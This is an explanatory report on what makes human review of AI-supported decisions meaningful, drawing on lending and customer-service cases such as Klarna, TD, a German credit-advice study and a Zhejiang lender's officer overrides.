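# Meaningful human review of AI-supported decisions when conversational systems serve very many customers

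## Human review of AI-supported decisions: the basic ideas

In human review of an AI-supported decision, a person checks what an AI system has proposed about someone else before the outcome is final. The proposal may be a score, a recommendation or a draft. At many banks, insurers, employers and public offices, an employee (the reviewer) confirms or changes it. In lending, the customer's first contact may also be with a conversational assistant, an AI system that deals with customers in text or speech, gathers their information, and answers, advises or passes them on. The arrangement is meant to combine the speed of software with a person's judgment. Whether customers get that judgment depends on what the reviewer can do with a file and actually does with it.

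### The path of a loan request

Suppose a self-employed plasterer wants to borrow €20,000 for a new van. She opens her bank's app, and an assistant asks what the money is for, what she earns and what she owes. Her income fell last year because a broken wrist kept her off work for four months. This credible reason for a bad year is soft information, meaning a fact or impression that is hard to record as data. The plasterer is therefore the first person who can alter the outcome, by mentioning the wrist. An employee who takes over the chat could also draw it out of her. If nobody asks and she does not think to mention it, the rest of the process will probably run without it.

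The assistant then turns the conversation and her documents into a record. In May the Canadian bank TD (2026) announced AI agents that do much of this work for mortgages and home-equity credit. They classify the client's documents, extract the key figures, calculate income, check the numbers against some of the bank's policy requirements, look for discrepancies and write a summary memo for the underwriter, the employee who assesses the loan. In TD's early results, the average time fell from 15 hours to under three minutes. An employee still makes the final decision, according to iPhone in Canada's *TD Bank Just Cut Mortgage Paperwork From 15 Hours to 3 Minutes* (2026).

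At this stage, anyone who compares the record with the documents can find errors and change the outcome. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank in which a language model checked 11 corporate loan files against 36 lending rules. The files held 13 known policy exceptions, which are departures from policy that the bank may allow if staff document them. The model marked 11 and missed two, one of them because the file listed the conditions of an earlier loan and the model failed to identify which loan they applied to. It also raised false alarms, but it found gaps that the bank's staff had overlooked, including missing collateral.

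Next, a scoring model estimates how likely the plasterer is to default. Suppose the estimate is 9 percent and the bank lends only below 6 percent, so the system recommends refusal. People chose the model and set the cut-off, and they can change it, but only for all applicants at once. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, does not count this work as human involvement in her decision. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that design happens long before anyone decides about a particular person, so it cannot alter a specific outcome.

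The reviewer now receives the file and can confirm the refusal or override it. An override is any departure from the AI's recommendation, and it may correct an error or create one. The bank then tells the plasterer the decision. If she objects, a person may look at the case again, which is the last chance to change the outcome.

### Before the decision and after it

Human involvement and human intervention are different safeguards, and the ICO warns against confusing them. Human involvement is a person's part in making a decision, before it takes effect. Human intervention, as the ICO explains in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), comes after an automated decision, when the customer asks a person to review it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system profiles card customers and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. The bank offers human intervention but has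 no human involvement, because nobody looks at an individual case unless the customer challenges the decision.

The difference between intervention and involvement affects which errors a person sees. A lender can wrongly approve a loan to someone who then defaults, or wrongly reject someone who would have repaid. Customers rarely appeal against a loan they wanted and received. Intervention therefore covers almost no wrong approvals, and only those wrong rejections that customers complain about. Involvement can catch both kinds of error if the reviewer is in a position to spot them.

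### What makes a review meaningful

A human review is meaningful if the reviewer has, and uses, the information, competence, authority and time needed to change the outcome. Legal rules on automated decisions set similar conditions. The plasterer's file shows why each of these conditions is necessary.

Suppose the reviewer's screen shows "9 percent, refuse" and nothing about the wrist. The reviewer lacks information, and so has no reason to disagree. AI-written summaries make this more likely, since a reviewer who cannot open the documents behind a memo can check only whether the memo is consistent with itself. A second reviewer sees the note but does not know that the model uses only annual income, and assumes that the score already allows for the injury. This reviewer lacks competence. A third reviewer understands all this and would lend, but lacks authority, because every override needs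 a manager's signature and counts against the reviewer at the yearly appraisal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines authority as being able to override without harm to one's career, even when working under a throughput target, which is a stricter standard than having an override button. A fourth reviewer has forty seconds per file, which is too little time to reach a note on page six.

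In practice, several conditions tend to fail together. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes one such case. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the formal power to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

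The last words of the definition, "who uses them", refer to the reviewer's intentions, which an employer cannot simply supply. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four requirements for an effective overseer: power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first roughly matches authority, and the second roughly matches information and competence. Time affects both knowledge and self-control, because a hurried or exhausted person cannot stay focused on the task. Intentions are a separate matter. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised automated debt claims against welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. According to the EDPS, its employees in theory had both the power and the understanding to stop a bad claim. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets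 that put volume ahead of accuracy.

A check that fails in these ways is a nominal review, which exists on paper but doesn't change outcomes. It can be worse than no check at all. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes its title from the habit of offering a "human in the loop" as reassurance without examining much of what that human does. Nobody seems to have measured well how common nominal review is, although the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

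### Augmentation, replacement and the removal test

In augmentation, AI adds to what a person does, and the person's judgment still affects the outcome. In replacement, the AI's output is the outcome, whether or not a person signs it. The two can look identical on an organisation chart, but one can tell them apart by asking which outcomes would change without the reviewer.

The test should compare the reviewed process with one in which each recommendation takes effect automatically. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a "gate", a person without whose contribution the process produces no decision, from a "switch", a person who can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine. If the bank simply removed the person who signs off, no loan would go out, so every signature would look decisive. Compared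 with the automatic process, someone who clicks "approve" on every file contributes nothing. This agrees with Baum and Laux's view that a person can be necessary to the process and still provide no oversight.

The final decision also has to be compared with the recommendation as it stood before the reviewer changed anything in the file. A good reviewer may call the plasterer, learn about the wrist, correct the income entry and run the score again. The new recommendation is to lend, and the reviewer agrees. A log of only final recommendations and final decisions would show no override, even though the call changed the result.

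The removal test is harder to apply to a reviewer who changes nothing because nothing was wrong. Baum and Laux grant that a reviewer who watches but does not intervene makes no difference to that particular decision, but point out that the reviewer would have stopped a defective one. A week without interventions therefore proves little. The test is informative only over a set of cases that includes some in which the AI was mistaken.

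It matters which outcomes would change, not just whether any would, because the same process can be augmentation for some customers and replacement for others. A lender's reviewers, for example, may think hard about files near the cut-off and accept the AI's recommendation on the rest with little thought. The "final call" alone is not enough to classify TD's process. The bank's announcement gave the time saved, but not how often underwriters find a memo wrong.

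### Why agreement does not settle the matter

Organisations can easily measure how often reviewers agree with the AI, more easily than anything else about the review. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS comments that such a rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers' judgment was independent. Both readings are possible because agreement depends on how good the model is as well as how attentive the reviewer is. If a model is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 percent of the time.

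An invented lender makes the point concrete. Its model issues 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and three reviewers handle the same files.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations changed | Agreement with the AI | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 | 100% | 100 |
| Reads carefully | 80 of 100 | 20 of 1,900 | 95% | 40 |
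| Changes 100 files at random | 5 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 95% | 190 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same agreement rate, but the careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors, while the random one nearly doubles them. The random reviewer still passes the removal test because outcomes change. The test therefore distinguishes augmentation from replacement but doesn't show whether the augmentation is worth having.

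Answering it requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that reviewers find and correct, and the wrong-override rate is the share of its correct decisions that they change for the worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) analyzes the checking of AI-assisted work this way, using signal detection theory, a standard method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they act. The measure of how well reviewers tell wrong decisions from correct ones is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA), where H is the detection rate, FA is the wrong-override rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The careful reviewer, with a detection rate of 80 percent and a wrong-override rate of about 1 percent, scores roughly 3.1, while the random reviewer, with both rates at 5 percent, scores zero.

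The same theory shows why a good reviewer of a good model should seldom override it, and why a lender may want a low override rate. In the example, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If a missed error and a mistaken override are equally bad, the reviewer should depart from the AI only on evidence that is at least 19 times likelier when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. If a missed error is four times as bad, the threshold drops to just under five. However, a lender cannot easily calculate the two rates from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

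Reviewers can rely on an AI's recommendations too much or too little. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a recommendation without checking it enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found this bias in both novices and experts and found that training alone does not prevent it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), making people decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but participants preferred designs that let them skip this step. Algorithm aversion means discounting an AI's recommendation even when it is the better guide. For example, a loan officer may feel diligent while overriding good recommendations and making worse decisions.

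All of this takes a person's time. One assistant can take on many more customers at little extra cost, but a reviewer who gets twice as many files has half as long for each. Any lender can calculate how much time its reviewers have per file.

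## Assistants that talk to customers: service desks and credit advice

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and, by the company's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the announcement's text in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers finished their business in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and satisfaction was level with that for human agents.

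The estimate of 700 agents is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for about 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. Human agents often handle several at once, which explains part of the gap. The assistant may also have received many simple questions that a person would have answered quickly too. If so, equal satisfaction is less impressive than it looks, because the human agents had the harder questions.

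By May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had changed his tone. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". Klarna would invest in human support again, and in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* he promised that customers could always reach a human if they wanted one. The change, which ITPro called a U-turn, was modest. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it was hiring freelance service agents but still didn't replace employees who left. At an event in London, Siemiatkowski described human customer service as "always going to be a VIP thing".

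Klarna kept the assistant and added some people to work alongside it, and the assistant has meanwhile taken on more work. In November 2025 Klarna said it did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). In a February 2026 release, Klarna said its headcount had fallen 49 percent since the end of 2022 while revenue had doubled, and credited AI. By November 2026 Klarna had 122 million active customers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). That month it also gave a small group of users a separate assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

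When the assistant finishes a conversation by itself, its answer is the outcome, so for that customer it has replaced a person. Promising a human on request adds only human intervention. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality is a chief executive's judgment of the whole arrangement, so we can't tell from it which answers were worse.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made its mistake earlier, when it estimated how much work a bot would save. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot that sorts incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank claimed that the bot removed 2,000 calls a week, while staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The union said that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to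 answer calls. Both accounts could be true, since if a bot takes 2,000 calls but customers make 3,000 more than before, staff still have 1,000 more to answer. In August the bank dropped the cuts and admitted to Information Age that its assessment had been an error.

### Suggestions that only the agent sees

Other companies keep a person in the conversation and give the AI's output to that person. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a tool that follows a customer's chat and suggests replies to a human agent. Only the agent sees the suggestions, and may use, edit or ignore them. The tool ran on GPT-3, a language model far weaker than current ones. The tool's developer had trained the model further on the firm's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

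The firm sells business software, and its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small American companies. The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. About 1,600 of the agents received the tool, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. They got it at different times because the two trainers could hold only a few sessions a week. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each agent's work before and after getting the tool with the work of agents who didn't have it yet.

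Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower customer ratings. The tool seems to have passed on the habits of good agents, which helps beginners most. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

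This is clearly augmentation. On average, agents followed only 38 percent of the suggestions. Without the agents, customers would also have received the other 62 percent. But an agreement rate alone doesn't show whether agents rejected the bad suggestions or the good ones. Agents who followed more suggestions at the start gained more, which is evidence in the tool's favour, though they may have differed in other ways. The best agents also followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had dipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them may have relied on the tool too much, accepting an adequate reply because a better one would take more effort.

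The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which made it possible to check whether agents had learned from it. During these outages, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still handled chats faster than before they had the tool, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. The outages were rare and the estimates are rough, but they suggest that working with an AI can build a person's skills as well as erode them. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba has adopted a similar design for its shopping platform Taobao, where the AI proposes a diagnosis and a solution that only the agent sees.

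Klarna's figures and the agent study measure speed, resolved problems and customer satisfaction, which a company can observe within days. They don't measure the quality of credit decisions. A customer who gets a loan she can't afford may be satisfied with the chat, and the mistake may only become clear a year later. Klarna does publish its provisions for credit losses, which fell from 0.72 to 0.65 percent of the value of purchases in late 2025, but it attributes the fall to its underwriting, which is separate from the service desk.

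The agents in the study were also talking to the customer and could ask another question before accepting a suggestion, which a loan reviewer often cannot do.

### The steps of credit advice

German law divides advice on a loan into exploration, assessment and recommendation. The rules at first covered only mortgages, and the government planned to extend them to ordinary consumer loans from 20 November 2026. *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026), a report from the Institute for Responsible Finance in Hamburg, compares these rules with what banks do. It draws on ten interviews with experts from banks, consumer advice centres, credit broking and universities. Consumer advisers mostly meet people whose loans have gone wrong, so the interviews are better evidence of how advice fails than of how often it fails.

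In the exploration, the adviser finds out how much the customer needs and what for, how long she wants to take to repay, and her personal and financial situation. For long loans, this includes how her family and income are likely to develop. An assistant can fail here, as human advisers do, by leaving out a question or accepting a vague answer. According to the consumer advisers, banks rarely ask what an ordinary loan is for, unless it is for a car or to pay off other debts, and never discuss possible changes in the customer's life.

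Software already catches some gaps at this stage. If a customer owns no home, the program that many banks use checks for a rent figure or an explanation, such as living with a partner for free. This check detects entries that are inconsistent with each other, so it would miss a salary that will fall next spring if the current figure is consistent with the rest of the file.

In the assessment, the lender compares possible contracts with the customer's needs and weighs the risks she is likely to face during the loan, such as the end of a fixed-term job, a separation or retirement. An assistant may have all the facts and still fail, for example by projecting today's salary over the whole term, or by considering only the loan that the bank most wants to sell. The interviewees were familiar with both faults in human advisers. Banks tend to offer low monthly repayments, which lengthen the loan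 and raise the total interest, and don't explain the alternatives. Advisers mention personal risks such as unemployment, if at all, when they are selling insurance against them.

In its recommendation, the lender either names one or more suitable contracts or tells the customer that it can't recommend any. One consumer adviser said that banks never give the second answer for standard products. An assistant that always ends with an offer would do the same. An assistant could also steer the customer by highlighting the bank's preferred option or leaving out a drawback. For instance, a balloon loan has low instalments but a large final payment, and the interviewees said that advisers regularly fail to discuss whether the customer will be able to pay it. German law doesn't require the lender to give reasons for its recommendation, but Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ think an AI tool should give them,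 so that both the customer and the human adviser who checks the tool can follow them.

The assistant should be compared with the advice customers actually get, not with an ideal adviser. One interviewee described an elderly couple who could no longer pay their instalments and had used up their overdraft. Their adviser enlarged the loan to clear the overdraft and added an insurance policy, leaving them with a higher instalment than the one they already couldn't pay. For small loans, there may be no adviser at all. Someone who needs €1,000 or €2,000 typically gets no real advice and an overdraft, which is among the most expensive kinds of consumer credit.

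This is partly why Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ favour a tool that can advise on its own, with people available, while eight of their interviewees preferred one that supports a human adviser. The interviewees argued that an adviser's personal impression shows whether a customer could cope with losing a job, but the interviews can't test this claim about human judgment. They also argued that an adviser can review and correct what the tool produces. That is easier to defend, but it depends on what the adviser gets to see.

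### The question nobody asked

Suppose a laboratory assistant asks her bank's app for an €8,000 loan for a new kitchen, repayable over four years at 8 percent interest. The AI asks what she earns and spends, whether she has other debts and whether she has a job, and she answers truthfully. It never asks whether her contract has an end date or whether she expects her income to change. Her contract ends in seven months, and after that she has only a part-time job lined up.

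| Per month | Now | After the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Income after tax | €2,100 | €1,500 |
| Rent and living costs | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| Left before the loan | €500 | –€100 |
| Instalment | €195 | €195 |
| Left after the loan | €305 | –€295 |

The reviewer sees only the middle column, presented as a summary: employed, income €2,100, costs €1,600, no missed payments, instalment affordable. The model estimates a 3 percent risk of default, and the bank lends below 6 percent, so the recommendation is to approve. Every line of the summary is true. The reviewer can compare the income with the payslip, recalculate the instalment and rerun the score, and all three will match.

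Even the score is correct, given only the applicant's record. Suppose 100 applicants have exactly this record. Five of them have a large fall in income ahead, and 30 percent of people in that position default. The rate among the other 95 is about 1.6 percent, so the average for the whole group is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1.6, or about 3 percent, which is the figure a well-made model should give. But the laboratory assistant is one of the five, so her risk is 30 percent. The model estimates P(default | record), whereas the bank needs P(default | record and coming fall in income).

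More care won't help a reviewer who has only the summary. The five bad loans look the same there as the other 95, so a reviewer who refuses one in ten files will, on average, refuse one in ten of the bad loans and one in ten of the good ones. The detection rate then equals the wrong-override rate, so d′ is zero, as it is for a reviewer who changes files at random. A second reviewer or a second AI would do no better with the same summary.

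Errors are hard to catch even when they appear in a file. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. A reviewer of the kitchen loan would have a harder task, because the file contains no wrong entry.

A reviewer who can read the transcript would have a better chance of catching what the summary leaves out. The customer may have mentioned that she wants the kitchen finished before her work project ends in spring, and the AI may have dropped this because the summary had no field for it. The transcript also shows which questions the assistant asked. A short summary can omit both questions that nobody asked and questions with reassuring answers, so the reviewer can't tell them apart. A lender could partly fix this by adding a line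 such as "expected changes in income: not asked". The reviewer would then know where to look without reading the whole chat, which takes eight minutes for 2,000 words at 250 words a minute.

If the customer never mentioned her contract, the transcript can only show that the information is missing, and somebody has to call her to get it. The caller need only ask whether she expects her income to change in the next four years. She can answer without giving a reason, which is useful because the reason may be an illness. As Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ point out, the EU's new consumer credit rules bar lenders from using health data to assess creditworthiness. Some customers will lie or won't know yet, but this one had told the truth throughout and would probably have done so again.

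The answer need not lead to a refusal. The reviewer could suggest a cheaper kitchen and a smaller loan, as many lenders do when an applicant can't afford the amount requested, or advise her to wait until she has found more work. Either way, the reviewer should correct the record and run the score again.

Calling everyone with such a record is a reasonable use of time. A hundred five-minute calls take a little over eight hours and would find about five customers like her, one or two of whom would have defaulted. Adding the question to the assistant's script takes even less time and protects every later customer, so a reviewer who discovers the gap should report it as well as correct the file. No script will cover everything, though. A bank can easily add a question about fixed-term contracts, but it is unlikely to have thought of asking about broken wrists.

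### Getting from the assistant to a person

The laboratory assistant could have asked for a person, but she had no reason to, because the chat went smoothly and she got her loan. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ recommend offering human help during the exploration and after the recommendation, at a branch, by phone or by chat, for customers who don't understand a question or the reasons for a recommendation. EU law also lets people ask for a human review after certain automated decisions, but both safeguards rely on customers noticing that something is wrong.

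Customers who know little about finance are the least likely to notice. Interviewees said that some don't know what an effective annual interest rate is, or how the monthly repayment affects the length of a loan. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ suggest more explanation, a slower process and the option of a human adviser for inexperienced users. Offering the adviser at a particular moment, such as when a customer has misunderstood the same question twice, would help more than leaving the option in a menu.

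Other customers never get as far as a conversation. One consumer adviser had heard from customers that their bank checked their credit score at the start and then stopped advising them. Some banks also stop processing an application from a broker as soon as a credit database shows a negative entry. The customer may have a good explanation for the entry, but nobody at the bank will hear it. Many customers of Germany's cooperative banks choose a faster process themselves. A loan from another cooperative can take up to a week to approve, so they prefer a partner bank's loan, which comes with a digital application and an immediate decision.

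Companies can also choose which customers get to talk to an employee. If human service becomes a "VIP thing", as Siemiatkowski expects, the most valuable customers will get it first. He has also said that Klarna is hiring more people for its "always human" service, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, so more customers may get it. In lending, however, an employee helps most when the file leaves out something important, which has little to do with how much the customer is worth to the bank. A self-employed borrower with one bad year may need to talk to an employee more than a wealthy client with a steady salary does.

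A lender can instead set rules for sending customers to an employee without waiting for them to ask. The tool in the agent study gave no suggestions when it had too little training data on a topic, and the agent carried on alone. A bank might copy this by sending a customer to an employee whenever the model's prediction is uncertain. That would work for unusual records, but it would miss the laboratory assistant, whose record is ordinary and whose score rests on thousands of similar cases. The bank could catch cases like hers by requiring a call whenever the record doesn't show how long the customer's job will last, or whenever the loan outlasts the employment contract.

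The gap can also remain after the handover. An employee who takes over a chat will often start from the AI's summary so that the customer doesn't have to repeat her story, and may then ask only about what the summary covers. It would be better to begin with an open question about the next few years. Customers tend to trust advice more when a banker has checked it, so an employee who merely confirms the summary may leave the laboratory assistant more confident than before in a loan she can't afford.

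Mystery shopping, in which testers pose as customers, is one way to find such failures. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ recommend it for detecting manipulation and discrimination by an AI tool, but it would also work for finding questions the tool fails to ask. A tester could play a customer whose contract ends in seven months and mention this only when asked. The bank could then check whether the information reaches the person who approves the loan.

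## A lender that automated its loan decisions and then brought people back

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers decided on applications from 2016 to 2020. An AI system handled every application alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and an officer has made the decision after talking to the applicant. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the company's 2024 records to estimate what the officers add.

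The company gave two reasons for bringing people back. Competition was pushing it to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for whom soft information probably matters more, and regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 percent, which made it harder to cover high risks by charging more. It did not say that the AI had lent badly. To see why the cap matters, suppose 20 in every 100 borrowers of a certain type repay nothing. The lender must charge the other 80 at least 25 percent to get its money back. The AI could lend to the whole group at 30 percent if there were no cap, but under the cap it has to refuse them all unless someone can tell which 80 will repay.

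### The meeting and the written reasons

Customers apply through an app, a website or a branch, where a customer officer helps them and collects their information. The AI combines this information with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry and records of personal spending. It recommends whether to approve the loan and suggests an amount, interest rate and repayment period. It makes these suggestions even when it recommends refusal, so the loan officer always has a starting point.

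The company assigns each file at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer then decides, sets the terms and writes down the reasons, including anything new from the meeting. The laboratory assistant with the kitchen loan might well have mentioned her contract in such a meeting.

The officers made 61 percent of the loans in the study against the AI's recommendation to refuse them. By the removal test this is clearly augmentation, but it consists mainly of approving applicants whom the AI would have turned away. According to the company, officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI has approved, though they may change its terms.

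### Measuring the officers' contribution

To find out whether these overrides paid off, Chen and colleagues compared two profits for each loan:

contribution (%) = 100 × (profit under the officer's terms − estimated profit under the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

Profit here is the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent. In one example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. The AI's limit was half the officer's, so the calculation assumes the borrower would have drawn half as much under the AI's terms, which would have earned the company 3,491 yuan. The difference is 2,442 yuan, so the officer's contribution is 2.44 percent.

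The sample covers 18,490 loans by 24 officers. On average, the officers granted higher limits than the AI recommended (161,846 yuan against 126,947), lower rates (14.5 percent against 18.2) and longer repayment periods (about 25 months against 17). Average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, against an estimated 12,109 under the AI's terms. That is a gain of 1,044 yuan, or nearly 9 percent, before subtracting the officers' pay.

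The officers' contribution varied widely from loan to loan. It averaged only 0.2 percent of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Their changes reduced the value of about 43 percent of the loans, so an override was not much more reliable than chance. The 43 percent is not the share of overrides that were wrong, because it counts even tiny losses of profit and leaves out every application that ended in refusal.

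### Good and bad overrides

Chen and colleagues then examined when officers added more or less. They trained a language model to sort the officers' written reasons by topic and took the rest from company records. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
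|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Notes mention family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | –1.00 | –1.57 | –0.31 |
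| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | –0.60 | –0.88 | –0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues' usual pace | 41% | –0.70 | –0.60 | –0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | –1.47 | –1.32 | –1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | –0.48 | –0.35 | –0.74 |
| Decision at a peak hour | 26% | –0.23 | 0.00 | –0.60 |
| Decision just before or after a holiday | 5% | –0.39 | –0.22 | –0.85 |

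Soft information helped. One officer noted that a borrower's son would help to repay if necessary, and another that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. The plasterer's broken wrist would be the same kind of information. The effects of soft information equal 3.5 to 7.5 percent of the standard deviation, and each is at least as large as the officers' average contribution.

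It is less clear that the company needed a person to get this information. Its AI worked from data and didn't interview applicants, so the study can't separate the value of asking a question from that of judging the answer. A conversational assistant could also ask about a lawsuit. Judging whether the son means what he says is harder, and written statements may be becoming a less reliable guide. Cong's *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* reports that loan applications convey less soft information when applicants use ChatGPT, probably because the texts become more alike.

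Personal ties and approval targets made overrides worse. Officers from the borrower's home province contributed a full point less, which suggests favouritism, although they might have been expected to know more about the borrower. Officers are also supposed to visit the customer officers to prevent them from misrepresenting applications, and probably do so less often in remote areas. The number of approvals is a key target, and a large screen in the meeting room shows everyone's progress in real time. Officers who had fallen behind the usual pace contributed 0.7 points less.

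The largest effect, 23.8 percent of the standard deviation, concerns borrowers who also owe money elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute it to algorithm aversion. They argue that the AI is better at such complicated cases and that officers should know this, since their screen marks these files. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model". But the figure shows only that officers did worse on these loans, which may have been difficult for them. Asking for documents that the AI has already processed is an even weaker sign of aversion, because a careful reviewer would do the same. That effect weakens when the analysis includes all the circumstances at once.

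A rough calculation from the averages suggests that officers reduced value by about 0.7 percent of the amount lent to borrowers with other loans and added about 0.8 percent of the amount lent to everyone else. Whatever the cause of this difference, the company might do better if officers kept closer to the AI's terms for borrowers with other loans.

Fatigue had a smaller effect. Contributions were 0.23 points lower between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, when officers approve the most loans, and 0.39 points lower around holidays. Time of day is only an indirect measure of fatigue, since an officer at a busy hour may be rushed rather than tired.

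The twelve circumstances, together with the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer, explain only 3 percent of the variation in contributions. The circumstances are useful for designing the officers' work, but would hardly help a manager predict which override will turn out badly.

### A new way of evaluating officers

Until mid-2024, the company did not explicitly evaluate its officers on the quality of their loans. On 1 July it began to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with much larger gains, and the loss on borrowers from the officer's home province shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3.

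Losses linked to algorithm aversion increased, and decisions at peak hours, which had been no worse than others, were now 0.6 points worse. Chen and colleagues think officers who had to answer for defaults relied less on the AI and found each decision more tiring. Falling behind colleagues also harmed officers' decisions more than before, perhaps because half of their evaluation still depended on the number of loans they approved.

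The new rule may not explain all of this. At about the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that finds customers. The same executive had previously overseen both. Every officer came under the new rule at once, so the study has no comparison group.

### The profit under the AI's terms

Nobody observed what the company would have earned if it had followed the AI. In the example above, the borrower drew 100,000 yuan, which the AI's limit would also have allowed. If he had drawn the same amount at the AI's higher rate, the company would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would be –1.05 percent instead of +2.44 percent.

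Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more. But an officer who learns that a customer needs 200,000 yuan will set a higher limit for that reason, so the higher limit may not be causing the extra borrowing. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that borrowers would draw the same amount under the AI's limit, or all of that limit if it was lower, most of the effects shrank. Only six of the twelve circumstances still made a statistically significant difference, and peak hours and holidays no longer did.

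For the 61 percent of loans that the AI would have refused, the calculation assumes that the company lends the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, which the officers had set. The "AI" side of the comparison therefore depends partly on human decisions for most of the sample.

The calculation also assumes that a borrower is equally likely to default under either set of terms. Liu (2026), in a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the "most troubling" assumption. Suppose the AI recommends 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower can't keep up with the instalments. The calculation assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it counts half of the loss against the AI, even though the officer may have caused it. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the roughly 16 percent of loans on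 which a payment had been more than ten days late. Most of the results held, but this excluded the loans on which the harm from a bad override would be easiest to see.

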